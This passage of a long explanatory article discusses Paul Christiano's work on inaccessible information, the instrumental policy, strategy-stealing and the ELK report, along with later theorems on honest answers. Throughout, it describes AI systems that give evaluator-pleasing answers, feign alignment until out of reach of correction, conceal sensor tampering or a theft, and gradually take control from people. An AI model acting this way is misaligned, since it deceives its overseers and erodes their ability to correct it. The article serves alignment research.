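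M* may not always take less computation than BAD, either. Translating the model's beliefs takes computation, and a more complicated translation is likely to take more. BAD can also answer some questions without working out the truth. For example, if the evaluator judges Alice's mood entirely from her smile, BAD can answer from the smile and skip any further analysis of how she feels. Which of the two takes less computation then depends on how much of that analysis the model has to do anyway for its other predictions.

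### Choosing among true answers

An honest model still has to choose which true things to say. If someone asks how to design a chair, it could truthfully describe the strength of oak or the history of upholstery, and neither might be what they wanted. A commenter on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* argued that, for open questions like this, the honest program needs much more than a translator. To match the answer a person would give, it has to choose that answer from a huge set of true ones, which seems to require something very close to predicting the person.

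This objection makes M* and BAD harder to distinguish. If M* must predict what the questioner would find useful, it needs much of the machinery that BAD uses. The contrast is clearest for closed questions, such as how many chairs are in a room.

Christiano replied that developers should not train a model to reproduce one particular human answer. They could instead ask whether one answer is much more wrong than another, and train the model only to avoid answers that are definitely wrong. Training would then not penalise M* for giving a true answer other than the one the evaluator had in mind. Developers could leave most questions about what is useful or what a questioner takes for granted until they had a model that reported its beliefs on closed questions. For example, two AI systems could then debate which of several answers was best, with the honest model supplying the facts.

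Hubinger was more hopeful about generalization. He suggested training on closed questions until developers were confident they had the honest program, then using that program to answer open questions. He added that becoming confident was the hard part.

The commenter was not satisfied with either reply. A model might learn facts well from limited data because physical laws constrain the world tightly, but it was unclear whether people's preferences have a comparable structure. Debate might also only shift the problem to the judge, since developers would then need a model that judges honestly rather than merely predicting human judgments.

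The two policies can still differ sharply on ordinary questions. Another commenter doubted that they really differed, because people set up the training and decide what counts as a right answer. Christiano's counterexample was a model that reports that no one entered a datacenter when an intruder got in and altered the surveillance logs to hide the visit. The commenter pointed out that "no one" might reasonably mean "no unauthorized person", but that reading would excuse the answer only if the visitor had permission to be there, as a technician might.

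### What the model knows about its training

The argument does not apply equally to all models. A model that understands little about the evaluator will predict the loss poorly, so it may score much worse by trying to please the evaluator than by reporting honestly. Christiano thought that trying to please the evaluator should already score as well as honest reporting by the time models reached roughly human ability.

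Developers might therefore try to train a capable model without giving it much information about people or about how the training works, an approach Christiano considered in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). A model with no information about people at all would have no existing prediction of the evaluator to reuse.

He thought this would be very hard to achieve. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, so a model could learn about them from tools or buildings even if its training data contained no text about psychology. It would learn still more from being trained to answer human questions. A model with partial knowledge of people might end up with a policy between the honest and instrumental ones.

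Christiano's more general objection was that this would make safety depend on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from systems that keep getting better at working things out. He compared hiding facts about people from a model to relying on a cipher that is secure only until someone works out its design. A good cipher stays secure even when an attacker knows exactly how it works, as long as the key is secret.

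He preferred methods in which the model could know how its training worked and still be unable to predict its score. For example, other AI systems could take part in the scoring, and the score would become harder to predict as those systems became more capable. He conceded that hiding information about people would defeat the specific arguments in two of his posts, and said he might return to the idea if everything else failed.

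### How the instrumental policy differs from deceptive alignment

In "deceptive alignment", a model with a goal of its own behaves well during training so that its developers will not change it, then pursues that goal once it is safe from correction. Christiano described the instrumental policy as closely related but gave two differences. The instrumental policy can be defined without first defining alignment or deciding which models count as pursuing goals. He was also often thinking of models that seek a low loss for its own sake, not as a way to gain influence.

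A deceptively aligned model that concludes that training is over may stop cooperating, even on questions people can check. A model that follows the instrumental policy would keep giving the answers that would have scored best in training, and these will be right wherever the evaluator would have recognised a wrong answer. A surprise test on checkable questions might therefore catch the first model but not the second.

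A model can also leave out information without aiming to hide it. M does not report Alice's unhappiness because no part of it would put her feelings into words, whereas BAD leaves it out because another answer scores better, and would report it if that scored better. Astral Codex Ten describes a language model that, when asked what happens if you break a mirror, replied that you get seven years of bad luck. The post suggests that the same model might well call this a superstition if asked directly whether it was true. The model had learned to continue text in likely ways, and text about broken mirrors often mentions bad luck.

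## When knowledge people cannot reach becomes a danger

If a model never reports that Alice is unhappy, her colleagues miss a chance to help her, but this is hardly a danger. Christiano worried more that people could lose control of the future to AI systems that plan with facts people cannot check, and his argument depends on competition.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If she had one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow her strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this argument strategy-stealing.

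Christiano (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one trying to do something other than what people want, and flexible influence means resources useful for many purposes, such as money or energy. For example, if an unaligned AI could gain influence by building solar farms, people could use their own AI systems to do the same and decide later how to use the electricity. If people start with most of the world's resources and can always copy the AI's strategy, they should keep most of those resources.

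In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai questioned the idea at length and thought "assumption" was a misleading name for something people would have to work to make true. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

In 2020 Christiano restated the assumption in terms of two plans. Plan A would let an AI bring about some arbitrary outcome, such as a world full of paperclips. Plan A* would help people get what they want in the long term without putting them at a disadvantage in the short term, but people also have to be able to recognise it. Suppose an AI system offers a government 1,000 plans that would all lead to encouraging reports, and only one is A*. If the fact that A* leads to human flourishing is inaccessible, the government has no reliable way to pick it out. But a developer can train a system to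 find A if the fact that A leads to paperclips is accessible. People must then either make sure nobody acts on facts like the one about paperclips or find a way to access facts like the one about flourishing.

Christiano thought inaccessible information would become a safety problem under three conditions: people care about it, agents that don't take it into account lose out to agents that do, and some AI systems can use it to gain influence.

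### What people care about

Someone who cared only about living as long as possible might never need inaccessible information. If her life expectancy were accessible, she could ask an AI system which actions would extend it most and then take them.

Christiano doubted that what people care about is so easy to measure. A daughter whose father lives in a care home wants him to be well, and a smile on the camera feed is only a sign of that. People also care about what happens far away or long after their deaths. They want society to reach correct moral conclusions, which is different from believing that it has.

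A measurable proxy, such as the score on the care home's satisfaction survey, can work well as a substitute until somebody has a reason to manipulate it. If the home's funding depends on the survey, its managers may coach residents on how to answer. Christiano expected the same to happen on a larger scale if people cannot see much of what AI systems do. He accepted that good enough proxies might exist, or that people might be able to justify most important conclusions by reasoning they could follow. He was sceptical of both possibilities over the long term, but was unsure how bad the problem would be or how early it would arise.

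Most people would agree that they care about more than appearances, but how often this would change a decision is less certain. If the plan that looks best on measures people can check is usually also the best plan, people can care about hidden facts and still lose little by ignoring them.

### Gaining resources without seeing the whole picture

People might avoid judging the distant future by asking AI systems to keep them safe and build up their resources, and leaving the harder decisions for later. They would still need to know which plan would put them in a good position next year, and Christiano thought this too would depend on facts they could not check.

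Christiano illustrated the point with a company that makes every decision by A/B test, trying two versions of something and keeping whichever scores better on an easily checked measure. Suppose it tests a version of its website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel. Revenue rises that month, so it keeps that version, although customers now resent the company. He predicted that such a company would use up every resource it could not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its research would stop, and it would eventually be unable to hire.

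The example shows the harm in ignoring facts that are hard to measure, which are not quite the same as inaccessible facts. An engineer can find out whether code is maintainable by trying to change it, and a manager can find out whether people want to work at the company by advertising a job. Much of what ruins the company is therefore accessible by Christiano's own definition. He offered the example only as an aid to intuition. His worry was that superhuman businesses would depend just as heavily on facts that nobody could check.

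Judging every plan by its bank balance would not fully protect a company, because the balance on the screen may be false and even an accurate balance can miss a bad trade. If a supplier offers a discount in return for access to the company's designs, the accounts show the saving but not the leak. Christiano noted that rivals can exploit this by hiding the real downsides of the trades they propose.

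One commenter on the 2020 post proposed measuring resources by "average optimal value", which is how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals if they acted as well as possible, averaged over the goals. Suppose a town is deciding whether to spend its savings on a stadium, and may later want a sports club, a hospital or a better school. With the stadium, it could achieve 90 percent of what it would want from a sports club, 20 percent from a hospital and 10 percent from a school, an average of 40 percent. If it kept the savings, it could achieve 60 percent of what it would want from any of the three, an average of 60 percent. By this measure, the town is better placed if it keeps the savings, even though it has not chosen a goal.

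The commenter conceded that this number is itself inaccessible, since it depends on how well someone could pursue goals they will never pursue, though it might still be easier to access than a person's true moral values. Christiano agreed that access to it would be progress, but not enough, because it omits things like protecting people's ability to think their values through. It also depends on which goals go into the average, so a system that maximised it would work on AI safety only in whatever form served that mixture of goals.

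Dai asked what would happen if people did not realise that a resource was valuable. For example, they might neglect a technology that takes decades to develop while an unaligned AI invested in it. An AI system that respected its user's short-term preferences would repeat the user's mistake. Dai saw a tension between keeping a system correctable by its user and keeping it competitive. He suspected that Christiano relied on narrow preferences when arguing that a system would be safe, but on much broader ones when arguing that it could compete.

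Christiano answered that he meant short-term preferences on reflection, roughly what users would want if they understood their situation properly. A user may want to control her company even if she cannot tell whether she still does, and an AI system could act on that preference. This makes his position more consistent but does not remove the difficulty. When Dai asked in 2020 whether preferences on reflection might also be inaccessible, Christiano said yes, because they depend on how good the user's situation actually is.

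### Evidence from tasks that computers can check

A direct test of the second condition would compare organisations that use only checkable facts with AI systems that use everything they have learned. Recent research addresses the narrower question of whether AI improves more, and is used more, where a computer can check the results. If so, developers can push AI systems harder towards checkable goals than towards other things people want.

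Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposes a "law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The history of automated science seems to fit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes robot scientists that ran laboratory experiments on yeast and programs that searched for better machine-learning models, all with some objective test of success. It finds that newer research agents are capable but have too little independent verification. But *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) cautions that successes of this kind come from tasks too different to compare, so they cannot isolate the effect of good checks.

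*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained versions of one language model by reinforcement learning, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came either from an automatic check of the answer or from a reward model, a separate network that scores how good a response seems.

Every trained version improved on mathematics and programming by similar amounts. On one set of mathematics problems, the original model scored 71.6 percent and the trained versions scored between 77.6 and 81.0. On one programming test, the score rose from 58.5 to between 78.0 and 84.2. Scores on open-ended requests depended much more on the kind of training. On a test of such requests, adjusted for length and formatting, a version trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 77.0, while one trained on mathematics with automatic checks scored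 62.8.

These results count against a simple reading of Wei's law, since a model can get better at checkable tasks without training on them. They are weaker evidence about inaccessible facts, because scores on open-ended requests reflect what a judge prefers, and a model that follows the instrumental policy could score very well on such a test.

More tasks also become checkable as people write new checks. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers extended this kind of training from mathematics and code to finance and law, where language models act as judges and score answers against written criteria. But writing good checks is slow. *Veritas* (2026) notes that most tasks from real-world use come without a checking program, so developers cannot train on them until somebody writes one. Existing checks can also be poor. When 93 software developers reviewed 1,699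 programming tasks from a widely used benchmark, they flagged 61.1 percent because the tests might reject valid solutions. Training on a flawed check can teach a model to exploit the flaw.

Workers already use AI heavily for tasks that no program can score. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured AI use task by task in the United States. In their summary for the St. Louis Fed, based on nearly 14,000 workers, use was highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3 percent of those who do the task), preparing research reports (60.7) and analysing data for trends (57.5). Use was lower than predicted for tasks such as checking documents for accuracy, and in jobs that handle sensitive records. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, against a predicted 61 percent. The researchers point to privacy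 rules and the consequences of errors, but the survey does not show how much each matters. It also measures how often people use AI, not how well the work turns out.

Competition could push people to use AI even where checking its work is too expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives two conditions for automating a task safely. An AI system must do the task for less than a worker's wage, and the cost of human verification must be below some limit. Suppose the wage is $50, the system costs $2, and the limit is $20. If verification costs $5, both conditions hold. If it costs $500, the task is not safe to automate, but a firm that skips the check still saves $48 each time. A careful competitor may lose business to that firm long before anyone discovers the mistakes.

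Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models what happens when AI makes output cheap and the supply of human checkers stays fixed. Let G be the number of outputs, m the share of checking that machines can do, V the amount of human checking available, and κ the human effort that each output would need. The share of outputs that get checked is then

φ = min{1, m + (1 − m)V/(κG)}.

If machines can do 20 percent of the checking and there are enough people to do half of the rest, φ is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles and the number of people stays the same, φ falls to 0.4. If machines can do all the checking, φ stays at 1 however much output grows.

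Gan's data show little sign so far that AI has changed employment in this way. He scored 19,265 job tasks by how much they involve producing work or judging it. White-collar occupations that involve more production have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, and this pattern did not change after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident.

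None of these studies tests Christiano's second condition. A lawyer can check a contract that no program can check, so the contract's quality is accessible by Christiano's definition. To support the condition, researchers would need cases where an AI system gained an advantage from facts that nobody could check by any means, and people without those facts fell behind. Such cases are hard to study because the researchers would have to establish the hidden facts themselves. The findings do support the weaker claim that the checks developers can build strongly affect what they can train AI systems to do.

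### Goals that an AI system could pursue

The third condition is that some AI systems can use inaccessible facts to pursue ambitious long-term goals that conflict with human flourishing. If AI systems could never use these facts, people would only miss out on some benefits.

A system can act on a fact without reporting it. Suppose developers train a system to negotiate contracts and reward it for profit. If it detects that Alice is angry with her current supplier, it may win her business by making an offer that day.

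Profit on one contract is not a long-term goal, so the argument needs a reason to expect that some long-term goal is accessible. Christiano suggested that a system trained to maximise its reward over the next 50 minutes might generalise to maximising it over the next 50 years. Even if it didn't, it might pursue some other quantity that it could easily represent. He thought the best reason to expect a system not to plan over long periods was that it lacked the necessary abilities and knowledge. Once it had them, he thought it would probably use them somehow in unfamiliar conditions, especially if developers searched over many systems.

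This leads to what Christiano called the key asymmetry. To pursue flourishing, people need one particular quantity to be accessible, but danger requires only that some long-term goal that benefits from influence be accessible, and it hardly matters which. Suppose there are 100 such goals, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one is accessible is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

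The gap would be smaller if goals tended to become accessible together. For example, if long-term planning transfers either for every goal or for none, and there are no other obstacles, human flourishing is as likely to become accessible as making paperclips. An accessible goal causes harm only if somebody builds a system that pursues it, deliberately or by accident. Christiano left open how likely that was and how bad the result would be.

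He did not expect people to notice a clear moment of defeat. In a 2021 interview with Filan, he compared humanity to someone who is very rich on paper and keeps giving instructions, but nothing seems to happen and she can't find out whom to hold responsible. He thought it would be difficult to take work back from AI systems because there might be no other efficient way to get it done. By the time people realised things were going badly, the systems might also control the means of replacing them.

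### Whether the difficulty is knowledge or goals

Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, questioned how much of this danger comes from inaccessible information. He thought it reasonably likely that AI systems' reasoning would transfer to long periods as well as he hoped human reasoning would. In that case, people could have a system that reasoned well about flourishing, and the danger would come mainly from a system that applied equally good reasoning to a different goal. That is a problem of intent alignment, which Christiano defines as an AI system trying to do what people want it to do.

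If Shah is right, the asymmetry is much weaker, because good reasoning about flourishing is available as well. Developers would still have to find out which goal their system had. They may be unable to check this, so they might have a well-aligned system without good evidence that it was well aligned.

Kosoy was more pessimistic than Christiano about competition. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can search directly for the plan that makes the most of them, using everything it has learned. A system built to predict what a person would conclude after long thought pursues people's goals indirectly, which she expected to make it less effective. She added that parts of an AI system might develop goals of their own and use information that its developers could not reach.

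Christiano hoped that a way to unlock inaccessible information would remove this disadvantage. Kosoy thought it likely, though she gave no proof, that safety and performance inherently trade off, so any such method would either create a new weakness to attack or slow the system down in some other way. She proposed instead to secure a period in which people had aligned superhuman systems and nobody had deployed a powerful unaligned one, and to use that time to build defences.

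The danger also depends on the size of the trade-off. Suppose an unaligned system begins with 1 percent of the world's resources and increases them by 10 percent a year. If everyone else's resources grow by 9 percent a year, the system's share after 50 years is about 1.6 percent. If theirs grow by 5 percent, its share is about 9 percent after 50 years and just over half after 100.

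## How the problem relates to eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, eighteen months after his post on inaccessible information, Christiano published a report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on a narrower problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is information that a model represents and uses but that the people questioning it cannot observe. Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show, and it knows that someone will tamper with the camera so that the footage looks normal. The problem is how developers can train the model to tell them about the tampering.

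### From the 2020 post to the ELK report

Earlier in 2021, Christiano wrote about models that learn to predict how a person would answer a question instead of answering honestly, as developers want. He described this as a special case of the inaccessible information problem and did not know whether it was a minor part of alignment or one of its core difficulties. This case concerns only how a model answers questions, whereas the 2020 argument also covered what happens to people whose rivals can plan using facts those people cannot check.

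In that version of the problem, the model already understands people for other purposes. Christiano's post on world-model mismatches added the case of a model that learns to imitate people only in order to answer questions.

Christiano and colleagues made this the main case in the ELK report because it needs fewer assumptions and can arise for a model of any subject. It is also harder to prevent, because even if developers found a way to stop the part of a model that answers questions from reusing what the rest has learned about people, that part could still learn to imitate people by itself.

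Christiano also came to the problem through a worry that training might produce a capable agent with goals of its own. He hoped to avoid this by learning what such an agent would know without building it. But if what people learn comes in unfamiliar terms, they still can't tell whether a proposed action is dangerous unless they have a way to translate the knowledge.

The ELK report is connected to the 2020 post through its appendices. One cites Christiano's 2021 post on predicting human answers, and another relies on the strategy-stealing assumption. The main text doesn't use the phrase "inaccessible information" or cite the 2020 post. The report also credits a decade of earlier work by other researchers on similar problems, so the 2020 post is only one of ELK's predecessors.

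### The diamond and the two reporters

The main example in the ELK report is a security system that guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out whichever actions lead to footage that people like. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick. Developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The reporter could be a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms and answers "no", or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and answers "yes".

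More cameras would make the trick harder, and a guard could visit the room. Christiano and colleagues supported such precautions but did not want to depend on them. A system that plans well enough might defeat every sensor and, in the worst case, incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. They also did not want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

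The human simulator resembles the instrumental policy of giving whichever answer will score best, but it need not be trying to please anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the difference as structural. A human simulator has learned to work out its own answers from the footage, much as a person would, without using what the predictor has worked out about the theft. It answers hard questions wrongly because it lacks the ability to answer them. On this account, developers mainly need a reporter that looks up its answers in the predictor, rather than a better objective for the reporter.

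The distinction is clearest when the training answers contain no mistakes. According to the post, mistakes do make training more likely to produce a reporter that predicts what people think. With or without mistakes, the model as a whole still contains the information about the theft, because the predictor is part of it, and the people asking are still told that the diamond is safe.

### Ontology mismatch

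In this debate, an ontology is the set of basic concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. In an ontology mismatch, the model's concepts do not correspond to human ones, so translating between them is complex.

Translation can be simple even when the predictor and people use different concepts. Suppose people want to know whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, and the predictor has only a list of what is at each point in space. The translator needs only a short rule, even if the list is very long. It goes through the list, finds the diamond and checks which of the three places contains that point.

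Christiano and colleagues give a harder case based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, simple rules determine a cell's next state from its current state and the number of live neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this imaginary world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in the totals by objects that move around. One kind of object contains five live cells and moves diagonally.

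A direct translator needs a description of the exact pattern of cells that forms that object to report whether it is at a certain place. A human simulator needs only the totals and people's rules about how objects behave. Five cells are easy to describe, but an irregular pattern that fills a 1,000 by 1,000 region could take up to a million bits, one for each cell. The rule "it moves diagonally" would hardly be longer for the larger object. The direct translator can therefore be more complicated than the human simulator when objects are large enough. But the human simulator would be wrong whenever a different arrangement of cells produced the same totals.

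*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses physical examples like this because they are easy to analyse, but says real mismatches will probably be less tidy. For example, an AI system might predict the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. The report's main concern is systems whose reasoning people would not recognise as concepts at all. It also says that language models may mostly use familiar concepts that researchers have yet to identify, and it leaves open whether ontology mismatch makes up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

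A fact can be inaccessible even when the predictor's concepts match people's. A predictor might represent diamonds, thieves and cameras just as people do, and hold information about a theft that nobody could detect. A mismatch in concepts adds a separate difficulty, because the honest answer then takes more computation to produce.

### Comparing the two problems

| | Inaccessible information | ELK |
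|---|---|---|
| What people want to learn | Facts they cannot check or get by correct transfer, whether or not a model knows them | What a particular model already knows |
| Use of the model's internals | Not mentioned in the definition, but not ruled out | Allowed |
| Which questions count | Any, including whether a plan leads to human flourishing | In the narrow version, clear questions with unambiguous answers |
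| Role of competition | A source of danger, since people without the facts may lose influence | A limit on what a solution may cost |
| Long-term goals | Part of the argument for danger | Outside the narrow problem |
| What would solve it | Gaining access to the facts people need, or making sure nobody gains power from facts people lack | A training method whose model never gives an answer it clearly knows is worse than another |

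Christiano and colleagues spell out the last of these. They begin with a model that developers would have built anyway, such as the predictor. A solution must provide a version of this model that can also answer questions in ordinary language, and a way to train it with about as much computation as the original. The new version must run about as fast as the original and do the original task about as well. It must not give an answer if it unambiguously knows that another answer is better.

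ELK limits how much a solution can cost because developers compete. If an honest predictor cost ten times as much as an ordinary one, some developers would use the ordinary one and the danger would remain. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also aims for a method that works in the worst case, so a proposal fails if someone can describe one plausible way a predictor might work that would defeat it. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50 percent.

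"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not formally define "knows", but it lists signs that together make a strong case that a model knows a fact. The fact must have effects that people can observe and roughly understand. The model must also understand how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation must track the fact in a way that improves its performance. The theft shows these signs because the predictor tracks the picture in front of the camera to predict the footage correctly.

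The reporter in the diamond example reads the predictor's internal activity, and developers may also look inside the model when they train it. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new training methods, ARC said it suspected that better training data would not be enough, and that the loss would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

Suppose such a method worked, and a reporter correctly told developers about thefts they had no means of checking. The simplest model trained on checkable answers might still be a human simulator, in which case the thefts would remain inaccessible under a literal reading of Christiano's 2020 definition. They would count as accessible under Kosoy's version, provided the method was straightforward to use. Christiano's definition describes what people can get by checking and ordinary transfer, and a solution to ELK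 might give them more.

### Which questions count in narrow ELK

The narrow version of ELK covers questions that the person asking already understands and that have a clear right answer. It does not require a model to teach people new concepts or to settle borderline cases.

For example, suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, he replies "Paris", and she assumes he learned this at school. If a tiny machine has replaced part of his brain and produced the answer, a model that knows this must not tell her that he learned it at school. Now suppose she asks him to pick a number from 1 to 10, and tiny machines in his brain cause him to say 7. Christiano and colleagues would let the model say that this happened by chance. Alice had no explanation for the choice beyond randomness, so the model's answer doesn't confirm a false explanation.

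The same approach helps with the old belief that miasma, or bad air, causes disease. If ten guests at a party catch flu from each other, a model that knows about viruses may tell people who believe in miasma that miasma was present, because their word roughly refers to whatever makes illnesses cluster this way. If someone instead poisoned the guests one by one, the model should not blame miasma. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses less on whether the model teaches people the correct theory of disease than on whether it separates the ordinary explanation from an abnormal one that looks the same.

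### For whom the knowledge is latent

A fact can be latent for one party but not another, and Friedl and colleagues point out that the ELK report doesn't specify which party it means. They take "latent" to mean latent for whoever is asking the questions, and observe that all the difficulties in the report arise in exactly the cases where a fact is latent in that sense. Such a fact may or may not also be latent for the model.

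In the formal version, a variable is observable for someone making a decision if they have direct access to it at the time, and latent otherwise. A model can know more than its questioners about a latent variable because it observes more or because it reasons better. When Johann Galle pointed a telescope at Neptune in September 1846, the planet became observable for him. It was still latent for other astronomers, who had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In another example, a drone and its operator both receive the same laser measurements of a landscape. The shapes of the objects are latent for both of them, but only the drone can interpret the measurements.

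A latent fact can still be accessible. Neptune's position was latent for an astronomer without a telescope, but it was accessible because she could get one and check. Whether a fact is latent depends on what someone can observe at a given moment, while whether it is accessible, in Christiano's 2020 sense, depends on whether anyone could check it even once during training.

Friedl and colleagues also define an honest answer for cases in which the model is unsure, as the value the model considers most probable. Suppose a model that reads weather measurements thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the sun was shining. Only "yes" is honest by their definition, but "no" would hardly count as a clear failure by the ELK report's standard, because the model does not unambiguously know that "no" is the worse answer.

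Their definition assumes that the model and the people questioning it divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't cover ontology mismatch. They ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by keeping to clear cases, but they have no general account of what makes a translation correct either.

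### Testing the difference on three questions

Suppose the predictor knows that a plan would end with the diamond being stolen from the room. If nobody could detect the theft, both problems apply. If a guard could go in and look, the theft is accessible, but it may still be latent for the people choosing a plan, because they have only predicted footage to judge and the guard can look only after they have chosen. An honest reporter would be useful to them even though someone could check its answer later.

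Some facts, such as what the thief had for breakfast or the number of hairs on Caesar's head, may be ones that nobody can check and no model knows. Even a perfect solution to ELK would then produce only a guess or an admission of ignorance. This hardly matters for breakfast, but it could matter for a supplier's coming bankruptcy. If a rival's AI system knows about the bankruptcy and a company's own system does not, honest reports from the company's system won't help. ELK addresses the gap between people and the model they are questioning, but not any gap between that model and its rivals. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore assumes, in its wider plan, that people's AI is as smart as the unaligned AI it competes with.

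Christiano and colleagues place questions like "Will this plan be good for humanity over the next thousand years?" far outside narrow ELK, although such questions were central to the 2020 argument. A model that predicts camera footage may contain no judgment about what is good, so there would be nothing to elicit. The answer may also depend on ideas that people do not have yet, such as what would make an alien form of life matter morally.

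### Whether solving ELK would be enough

Solving narrow ELK would therefore not make every important fact accessible. Christiano and colleagues still thought there was a good chance that solving it would be enough to let people use powerful AI safely. In their view, people can leave the hardest questions to their future selves if AI systems keep them safe and give them time to become wiser.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sketches how this knowledge could guide an AI system's choices. The system considers different actions, each of which leads to a different version of its user tomorrow. Today's user asks clear questions about those versions, such as whether each has eaten and whether anyone has harmed her, and picks the one she would most trust to decide what happens next. If she will eat tomorrow if the door is locked tonight but miss a meal if it is left open, she will probably prefer the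 version behind the locked door. That version then picks a later one, and so on. The system takes the action it predicts the last person in this long chain would approve of.

An AI can keep a person safe, build up resources useful for many purposes, and wait for her to decide how to use them, without predicting in detail what she will think in the distant future. This would address part of Christiano's 2020 concern that people might be unable to tell which plan would leave them in a good position even a year later. A model that answers clear questions honestly could tell a company's owner whether she still controls the company. What she should ultimately do with it remains an open question until someone wiser can answer it.

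The plan works only if AI systems can keep people safe and reasonably happy while gaining influence as effectively as their rivals, and if people are content for those systems to do little else until people know what they want. Christiano had already defended similar assumptions under the name of strategy-stealing. Solving ELK would make these assumptions easier to satisfy but would not show that they are true.

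The plan also has to deal with manipulation that nobody can recognise. Suppose a marketer who wants more paperclips in the world designs a ten-second advertisement that changes a viewer's values over the next five years. The viewer sees nothing wrong on the day she watches it, and later she sincerely wants to make paperclips. Narrow ELK might not reveal the manipulation, because the change may look like chance from her point of view.

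"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tentatively suggests comparing many versions of her. If 999 of 1,000 advertisements that look equally harmless to her today would leave her with no special interest in paperclips, and one would leave her devoted to them, the system should give little weight to the exception. But sometimes the exception is the version to trust. People are used to one kind of air, and if most other mixtures slowly damaged their judgement, the healthy version would be in the minority. The system would therefore also need to favour conditions close to those in which people have lived so far.

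To make the comparison, the system must predict what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently, which goes beyond reporting what it knows about the actual world. Christiano and colleagues thought getting such answers might remain an open problem even after someone had solved narrow ELK.

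## What has been proved about rewarding answers alone

Christiano and colleagues argued mostly from examples and rough estimates. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues turned part of the argument into theorems about which AI systems can result from training when the reward depends only on a system's answers.

### The weather reporter

The main example is an AI system that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Each report gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. It doesn't record whether the sun was shining, although sunshine affects the measurements.

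They represent this with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows. Some variables describe the world, some are an agent's decisions, and some are the rewards it receives. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. Any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The weather reporter's diagram has these arrows:

- from sunshine to the temperature, rainfall and wind measurements
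- from the measurements and the question to the AI system's answer
- from the measurements, the question and the answer to the reward.

No arrow goes from sunshine to the reward, because the developers see only the reports. The developers and the AI system can both observe the measurements, but sunshine is latent for both. The system may still be able to infer sunshine from a warm, dry report.

The diagram also covers changes in conditions. For example, the training reports might come from a place where the temperature averages 10°C and later reports from one where it averages 20°C, or the wind gauge might jam and show no wind every day. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy, or way of answering, to every such change. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible average reward under all of them. If developers check answers about wind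 against a second weather station, a robustly capable reporter responds to a jammed gauge by estimating the wind from the other measurements instead of repeating "no wind".

### When honest answers are also true

An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, for every possible value y′,

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o),

where o is everything the agent observes and P_A is probability according to the agent's own picture of the world. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. An agent counts as honest only if every answer it would give, under any change in conditions, is honest.

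An honest answer can be false because the person giving it lacks information or has a wrong picture of the world. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right about offside 99 percent of the time can honestly make a wrong call by following a mistaken flag, because he has too little information to know better. Another referee, whose linesmen never make mistakes, can honestly make a wrong call by overruling a correct signal because he wrongly believes someone has bribed them.

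Theorem 4.1 rules out both kinds of error when the agent's observations fully determine the answer and the agent is capable enough. Its honest policies are then exactly its truthful ones.

The proof relies on earlier work by Richens and Everitt, two members of the same team. They showed that an agent that comes close to the best possible reward under every change in conditions must have a nearly accurate picture of what causes what. Suppose a report could only have come from a sunny day, so the true probability of sunshine is 1. An agent that puts it at 0.8 still guesses correctly, but one that puts it at 0.4 will honestly answer "not sunny". Once an agent is capable enough to keep its error below one half, its best guess is always correct.

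Few real observations settle a question completely, and even flags from linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time don't meet this condition. But rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the condition isn't met. Suppose an infallible video review gives the referee one point for each correct call. If he thinks a flag is 99 percent likely to be right, he can expect 0.99 points for following it and 0.01 for overruling it. He does best by reporting what he believes, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

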